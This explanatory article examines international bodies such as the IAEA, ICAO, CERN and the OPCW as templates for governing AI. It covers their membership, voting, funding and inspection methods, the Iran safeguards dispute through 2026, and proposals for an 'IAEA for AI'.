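# International organisations in other fields as models for governing AI

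## What international organisations do, and why AI proposals copy them

An international organisation is a standing body through which states act together on matters that none of them can handle alone. Most are intergovernmental organisations, meaning that their members are states, which usually found the body by treaty. In a multi-stakeholder organisation, companies, experts or civil society groups hold seats or votes, sometimes alongside governments. International organisations inspect nuclear plants, set rules for airliners and buy vaccines in bulk. Some employ thousands of people, while others are little more than a small office serving one treaty.

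Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders are modelled on one of these bodies. Examples include "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, and "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Whether a copy would work depends partly on how closely the AI problem resembles the one that states built the original to solve.

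### Three kinds of cross-border problem

States have little reason to build an organisation for a problem that affects only one country. The need arises when an activity has an externality that crosses borders, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in choosing it. Inside a country, the government can tax, forbid or subsidise the activity. Nobody has that power between countries, which makes public goods hard to supply. Whiteside (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, explains that one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and that typically nobody can shut others out of it. A lighthouse is the classic example. Ships that pay nothing can still see the light, so each shipowner has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

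In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into three types by whose effort determines the result. A block of flats has examples of all three. Keeping burglars out is a weakest-link problem, because one tenant who wedges the street door open gives them access to every landing, however careful the other tenants are. The state of the shared courtyard depends on aggregate effort, meaning how much all the tenants clean between them, so one idler makes little difference. Reporting a roof fire depends on a single best effort, because one tenant with a telephone is enough.

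The same types of problem arise between states. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary written just after the Bali climate conference of 2007. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and eradication might not succeed under such conditions, according to the commentary. Limiting climate change depends on aggregate effort, because even the United States and China, the two largest emitters, each caused no more than a quarter of the problem at the time. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country, which would have strong reason to act alone. Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, is less sure about this last type,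 because leaders who could pay for such a project would still prefer another capable country to do so, and the world may get too little of it.

Barrett's types have a simple mathematical basis. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had assumed the total supply of a public good, X, to be the sum of members' contributions, X = x₁ + x₂ + … It can also be the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, x₂, …), or the largest, X = max(x₁, x₂, …). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what self-interested parties do under each rule. In his model, party *i* gains vᵢ if the shared system works and bears a cost of cᵢ for each unit of its effort, xᵢ. Its expected payoff is therefore P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system works.

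Under the sum rule, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes, and everyone else free rides. If more identical parties join, their combined effort stays the same, although the best level for the group keeps rising. Under the minimum rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least active party. Many outcomes are then stable, from no effort up to the level the least motivated party would choose for itself. Where costs differ, adding parties makes the system less reliable because it raises the chance of including a very reluctant one.

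For the weakest-link case, Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and anyone who falls below it pays for the other party's losses. The parties can also coordinate on that level. International safety standards work similarly, except that no court can routinely make a careless state pay damages, so members rely on audits, bad publicity or the loss of market access. Penalties do little when a government lacks the staff or money to comply, and aid may work better in those cases. Anomaly notes that weakest-link problems give every country a reason to support the stability of all the others.

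Laboratory experiments support this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that players who moved in turn free rode least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum rule. The players were individuals, though, who did not answer to voters and industries at home as governments do. Barrett's book also has chapters on two tasks that cut across the three types: mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on common standards.

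Advanced AI fits more than one type. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that developing it creates global externalities, since people anywhere could misuse a capable model for cyberattacks or to design chemical weapons. That looks like a weakest-link problem, at least where a developer under lax rules releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to copy. Research on making AI safe is closer to single best effort, because one good published method can serve everybody, and Ho and colleagues expect it to be underfunded by default. Even rivals may have reason to cooperate on this research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assessed the risks of cooperating in four areas of technical work and found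 that methods for verifying agreements may be well suited to it.

### Two maps of the proposals

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of expert case studies with the company's own commentary, describes 2023 as a year of institutional analogies. That year, OpenAI's leaders called for a nuclear-style inspectorate. Siegele's article in The Economist, *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, named three preferred templates: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a setter of standards, CERN as a research outfit and the IAEA as a "nuclear cop". Existing organisations are appealing models because they show that governments once agreed to something comparable, and negotiators can start from their charters.

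Copying organisations from other fields is one of five options that Maas and Villalobos distinguish in *International AI Institutions*, a review of this literature. The others are relying on one country's laws to shape conduct abroad, applying existing international law as it stands, adapting existing organisations, and inventing a new kind of body. They warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much world politics has changed since, as states now tend to extend old rules and bodies instead of founding new ones. Some recent proposals build on existing bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, recommends a guiding and coordinating role for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

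Maas and Villalobos grouped the proposals that copy existing international organisations into seven models, according to what the new body would do. They counted 35 commonly cited examples and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Ho and colleagues had earlier listed eight functions, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance, and grouped them into four possible institutions. The table compares the two schemes, placing the four institutions where Maas and Villalobos put them in their own.

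| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Example | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | Difficulties that Ho and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Political pressure; little existing research |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | None | – |
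| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards that lag behind the technology; persuading states to take part |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization | As above, plus fear of secret cheating |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | – |
| International joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project | Access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from them |
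| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Frontier AI Collaborative | Spreading technology that also has harmful uses |

"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The schemes differ most on rule-making. Ho and colleagues put standards, help with applying them and possible monitoring into one organisation, while Maas and Villalobos separate coordination from enforcement. The separation matters because a government may accept common standards long before it lets foreign inspectors in. Microsoft concludes from its case studies that the choice of functions matters more than the choice of analogy, and that several bodies could perform those functions side by side. Microsoft sells AI and has a stake in the answer, but the point about functions doesn't depend on its view, because the IAEA alone appears in these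 schemes as a standard-setter, an inspectorate and the keeper of a bank of nuclear fuel.

### Members, money, votes and rule-breaking

To understand how an organisation works, it helps to ask who may join, who pays, how members decide, and what happens when a member breaks the rules. A label such as "standard-setter" gives little of this information.

Membership can be open to every state or limited to a club, and Maas and Villalobos describe the trade-off. Very broad bodies may be slow to agree and may settle for weak rules that every member will accept. A club of like-minded governments moves faster, but rules made without a major power, especially China in the case of AI, may fail to bind the people they most need to reach. Ho and colleagues add that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

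International organisations are funded in several ways. Members may owe assessed contributions, which are set by an agreed scale, often tied to the size of each member's economy. These make budgets predictable as long as members pay, but some withhold payment in protest. Members and other donors may also make voluntary contributions, often for a named purpose, so large donors gain influence over the programme that no charter gives them. Some organisations charge users fees. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, earns most of its income from applicants for patents and trade marks. In others, members invest capital and hold shares, as in a company. For AI, the researcher Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a global body that AI companies would fund without conditions.

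Decisions usually pass through three bodies. The assembly brings all the members together, typically once a year or less often, to approve budgets and broad policy. The council, sometimes called a board, is a smaller group of members that supervises the work between assemblies, and states compete hard for its seats. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general or secretary-general. Many treaties have a conference of the parties instead of an assembly, and committees of experts often do the technical drafting. Any of these bodies may hold the real authority. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wants an AI agency to follow the IAEA, where the Board of Governors, rather than the annual General Conference, has continuing oversight.

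Voting rules differ just as much. Under consensus, a decision passes when no member formally objects, so each member can block it. NATO works this way. A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half, such as the two thirds that the UN General Assembly needs for important questions. Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more, as in the International Monetary Fund, where a state's votes depend mainly on its financial stake. Consensus protects reluctant members but tends to slow decisions. Majority voting can leave a losing state with a rule it does not intend to apply.

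International organisations use several methods to check whether their members comply. Verification uses declarations, measurements and inspections to establish whether a member keeps its commitments. In peer review, experts from other members assess a state's laws and practice. Ho and colleagues rank the methods by how intrusive they are. Under the Paris Agreement on climate, states report on themselves. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, monitor whether governments have adopted the agreed rules and in some cases enforce them. IAEA inspectors visit sites, and the nearest AI equivalent would be inspections of large data centres. States are harder to persuade to accept the more intrusive methods.

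Detecting violations may change little if they have no consequences. When the Bali conference met, Canada's emissions were over 30 per cent above its limit under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and the treaty gave it no incentive to comply. Still, much international conduct rests on soft law, rules that states or firms are expected to follow but that are not legally binding, and many do follow them. Resources concludes that targets without enforcement are meaningless, which is too strong as a general rule. Members can also reward compliance through benefit-sharing, giving states technology, money or access in return for accepting rules.

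### Ten cases, most of them survivors

Most of the ten cases below are bodies that AI proposals already name: the IAEA, ICAO, FATF, the IPCC, CERN, the internet's naming authority and the global health funds. The others add contrasts. The chemical and biological weapons treaties each ban a class of weapon, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, unlike Kyoto, made headway on an aggregate-effort problem. States and companies jointly owned Intelsat, the satellite network, an arrangement that may interest governments now that private firms build the leading AI models.

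The organisations that AI proposals copy are not a random sample of those that states have founded. Well over a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist, and about half of those ended within twenty years of their founding. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, but it still counts 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. Technical and scientific bodies have also outlasted security organisations, so the achievements of aviation regulators are weaker support for an AI agency that would do security work.

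An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52 per cent alive and functioning, about 10 per cent essentially dead and nearly 38 per cent "zombies", which endure without being truly active. She argues that organisations stay active where their secretariats can attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing a body's meetings and activities with its past record instead of trusting its reputation.

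Someone who studies only famous organisations that still exist will find features they share, such as a strong council or a steady budget, and may conclude that these caused their success. But organisations that closed may have had the same features. Organisations that governments discussed but never founded are even easier to overlook. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. States never created it, but some AI researchers still cite it as a model.

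## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspecting nuclear material

The IAEA, based in Vienna, helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. It had 178 member states in 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements and their lessons for AI.

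### The bargain of 1957

The first attempt at international control of nuclear energy failed. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and its members spent six years arguing about where inspectors could go and what they could measure. The UN dissolved it in 1952, as Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the IAEA's governing board. In 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Governments would keep their own nuclear programmes, and a new agency would channel nuclear material into peaceful uses. The IAEA came into existence on 29 July 1957.

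Under its founding treaty, the Statute, the IAEA offers countries help in exchange for inspection. Members can supply nuclear material, equipment or expertise through the agency, and a country that wants a reactor can apply for them. In return, that country promises not to use the help for any military purpose and admits inspectors. The Statute gives the inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If the country breaks its promise and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop the help and ask for the material back. The Statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of the five leading nuclear countries (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States).

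The bargain had a large gap because countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from one another, and a country that built its own plants without the agency's help did not have to accept inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, filled much of this gap. Its members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system for verifying that the material stays in peaceful use. The duty to accept comprehensive inspection therefore comes from a separate treaty, and an AI agency founded without one could visit only the developers whose governments invited it.

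Help with peaceful nuclear technology can also spread the means to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### Who decides and who pays

The Board of Governors, which runs the agency between the annual General Conferences, has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats based on nuclear capability. It names the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from any of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with quotas for the regions. Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget needs two thirds, so no single state has a veto.

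States disputed this formula. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, argued that there would be no agency without the producers and that they had a right to seats. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age. According to Mayhew, the drafters settled on 23 seats, a compromise that members later called a "delicate balance" and were reluctant to reopen.

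The Board can reassign the 13 capability seats every year as countries advance, but adding seats is much harder. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* explains that two thirds of all members must accept the change. It still had not taken effect in 2026. Twelve member states cannot sit on the Board because they belong to no regional group, according to VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's study.

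Members pay for inspections through assessed contributions, on a scale that follows the UN's principles. A member that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote unless the General Conference accepts that it could not pay. Technical aid, such as radiotherapy equipment for hospitals, relies mainly on voluntary contributions to the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund. Inspections therefore have more secure funding than aid, and developing countries, many of which joined for the aid, have long complained about this difference.

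### How safeguards work

Safeguards mostly concern plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. In a country with an NPT safeguards agreement, safeguards work roughly as follows.

1. The government declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and the design of each plant that handles it.
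2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves, and regularly takes stock of what remains.
3. Inspectors compare these accounts with the material itself. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples.
4. Between visits, cameras film the places where material could move, and inspectors can tell from seals on containers whether anyone has opened them.
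5. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Such particles are hard to clean away, so this environmental sampling can expose work that nobody declared.

The accounts produce a figure known as material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With perfect measurement, this figure would be zero unless someone had removed material. In a real plant, some material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error, so the figure is rarely zero and inspectors have to decide how large a gap matters.

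IAEA inspectors use a measure called the "significant quantity". The agency's 2022 glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines it as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, according to the agency's table as reproduced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

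If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg even when nothing is missing. This is ten significant quantities, so someone could in principle remove enough for several bombs without the loss being clearly detected in the accounts. Taking stock every month helps, because 1 per cent of a month's 667 kg is less than 7 kg. But if the instruments always err in the same direction, the monthly errors still add up to 80 kg over the year. The agency therefore relies heavily on cameras and seals as well as accounts at large plants.

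Some critics think 8 kg is far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. By that standard, the plant above could not account for about eighty significant quantities.

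### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

Even careful accounting of declared material cannot reveal a plant that a government never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited regularly throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at a site inspectors had visited for years, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

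The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there. But the Protocol is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline it.

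In North Korea, inspectors detected a violation but could not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, but samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to open two suspect sites, and in 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

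Libya secretly bought centrifuges and a weapon design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors did not find the programme. Libya gave it up in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the agency then helped verify that it was gone.

These three cases don't represent the agency's overall record, because a government deterred by the prospect of inspection produces no scandal. The agency applied safeguards in about 190 states in 2024, and most have never been found non-compliant. Nobody can say how many of them would have tried to build a bomb without inspections.

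### Iran, from 2002 to the end of 2026

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors investigated and found that the country had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.

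The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the terms at first, but Iran abandoned more and more of them as the sanctions tightened. The inspectors had no means of keeping the parties in the agreement, even though they had verified that it was working.

The agency had meanwhile spent years asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain them, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites before they could, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

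The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) has published what it presents as the agency's chronology, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the same day as another Board resolution. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 Grossi said that a US-Iran deal required access for inspectors, but Tehran kept the key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran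 deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 440.9 kg, which was the stock just before the bombing, had been enriched to as much as 60 per cent, so it contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is roughly ten significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is why Iran is commonly said to have had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

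Iran has continued to allow periodic visits to undamaged sites, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026. They have not returned to the bombed enrichment plants, and they still do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Grossi reported on 13 November that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. As Libnanews points out, this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors cannot tell whether it has without the records from cameras, seals and regular visits.

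The dispute was unresolved at the end of November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the Board on 19 November to readmit inspectors, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But Grossi had already told the Board, in the text that Tabnak published, that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. A government under bombardment still has a practical reason to hide its remaining material, and no inspection agreement can remove that reason.

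### The agency reports, the Security Council enforces

Under the Statute, the Board must report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, but in practice it decides when to do so. After the June 2025 finding that Iran was non-compliant, the Board put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

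Russia and China could not block that vote, because no state has a veto on the Board. Both have a veto in the Security Council, where a binding decision also needs nine votes in favour. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore described action by the Council as unlikely. A report from the same Board had led to sanctions in 2006, when the permanent members were willing to cooperate. The consequences of a finding depend at least as much on relations between the great powers as on the evidence.

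The agency's own penalties are weak by comparison. It can withdraw aid, recall material it supplied and suspend a member's rights. A country that runs its own enrichment plants loses little from any of these.

The rules are also lightest for the states with the most dangerous programmes. The NPT recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. They accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements, at selected civilian facilities, and can withdraw material under the terms of those agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The NPT obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but it assigns nobody to check that they do.

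An AI agency copied directly from the IAEA would thus inspect the countries that are behind in AI and largely exempt the leaders, the United States and China. That might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would do little about the risks from the most capable ones, which developers in those two countries build.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that something like the IAEA should eventually oversee work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the chips and processing used to train and run models. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The following month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,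 said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create it.

Belfield (2024) worked out a fuller version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then harmonise their rules, monitor whether governments apply them, and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. Shorter proposals tend to copy the inspectorate but leave out a counterpart to the NPT.

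In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called on UN members to work towards an international institution for AI, which Støre compared to the IAEA. It could set standards, facilitate verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. "Facilitate verification" is cautious wording, and it is a much weaker commitment than giving inspectors a right of entry. The initiative also asks companies to accept independent audits and mandatory tests before deployment.

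Thresholds for AI would serve a similar purpose to the significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors become concerned, such as 8 kg of plutonium. AI has no agreed equivalent. Belfield (2024) used the computation needed to train a model as the measure and described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. He acknowledges that capability would be a more direct test, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

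### Objections and replies

In a July 2026 interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, published as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, Grossi himself said he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance. He considers the world of algorithms so complex that nobody could cover what happens in Russia, China and the United States and honestly claim to be governing it. He would prefer a practical approach with some common criteria, and he wants to work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

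His objection is strongest against an agency for AI in general. The proposals from OpenAI and Belfield cover only the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train. Grossi's minimum guarantees from leading companies could even be a first step towards such an agency. But his comparison with Rosatom is imperfect, since most leading AI developers are private firms and the IAEA's legal agreements are with governments.

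Other critics doubt that the two technologies are similar enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and harder to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. It also changes quickly and unpredictably, whereas the IAEA took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after the exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

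Belfield replies that the largest AI projects are very physical, because they need huge data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. For many of the steps in making those chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas the comparable nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. His case assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute in large, visible facilities. He concedes that it would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Even if that assumption holds, someone would still have to show that inspectors can count compute as they count uranium. Iraq also showed that careful accounting at declared facilities can miss more important undeclared ones.

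Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that nuclear history remains useful where it does not match AI because it also teaches what is unlikely to work. One example is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, an AI inspectorate will have to wait until the United States and China both fear an unregulated race more than they fear each other's inspectors.

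Secrecy is another obstacle, because inspectors at an AI laboratory could learn trade secrets or, worse, copy a model's weights. The Statute forbids IAEA staff to disclose industrial secrets, but Iran's recent experience shows that this rule may do little to reassure a suspicious government. In November 2026 the United States offered a reward of 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to write to Tehran to say that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

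Enforcement would be just as difficult. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, so an AI agency that referred violations there, as the IAEA does, could not expect sanctions against either of them or their close partners. Belfield's chip agreement would avoid the Council by having the countries that make advanced chips refuse to sell them to a state that broke the rules. Those countries would have power over importers until the importers could make comparable chips themselves, but nobody would have the same power over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

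## The chemical and biological weapons treaties: one with inspectors, one without

Nuclear inspectors mostly visit plants that governments own or license individually. Chemical weapons inspectors also visit ordinary commercial factories, whose owners have competitors and trade secrets, so their work is a closer precedent for inspecting private AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon made from materials that also have peaceful uses, and nearly every state has joined both, but the biological convention has no inspectors.

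### The organisation in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It has 193 member states. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Members may not trade the most sensitive chemicals with non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. Under the treaty's *Article VIII The Organization*, members cannot expel one another. Expelling a violator could free it from inspections.

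The members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, which elects a 41-seat Executive Council to supervise the staff. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and 16 of the seats are reserved for the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Members elect the whole Council, unlike the IAEA's board, so even a great power can lose its seat. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed. It failed again in November 2026 with 46 votes, while Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia remains a member of the organisation and still has to accept inspections. The United States and China might hesitate to join an AI agency that could leave them without a council seat.

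Most Council decisions on important matters need the votes of two thirds of its members, or 28 votes. The Conference tries to reach consensus first, and if that fails, it needs two thirds of the members voting, not counting abstentions. No state has a veto in either body. As at the IAEA, members pay assessed contributions, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. A state that owns chemical weapons must also pay to destroy them.

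### Inside a chemical factory

The Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. Inspectors cannot watch every chemical, so the treaty sorts those of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and adds a broad group of other organic chemicals. The quantities in the table determine which factories must report their work and which ones inspectors may visit. They come from the full treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

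| Group | Example | Declaration required above, per year | Routine visits possible above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost any amount | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses, but not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
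| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics and a poison gas of the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A company reports to its own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Each member must set up a national authority for this purpose. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the authority's work on declarations, inspections and licences.

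The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit, partly at random for the less sensitive groups. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the notice is five days and the visit normally lasts no more than one day. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. They check whether the site makes what its owner declared and whether there is any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals.

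The inspectors could also learn valuable secrets, such as a rival's process for making a pesticide. During a routine visit, the host government can point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The treaty's rules for inspecting suspected violations develop this idea most fully, under the name "managed access". The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of opening all of them, and may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the result does not reveal what else is in the sample. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent.

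By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It planned 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from an annual 241 before the pandemic.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover declared sites. Article IX also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

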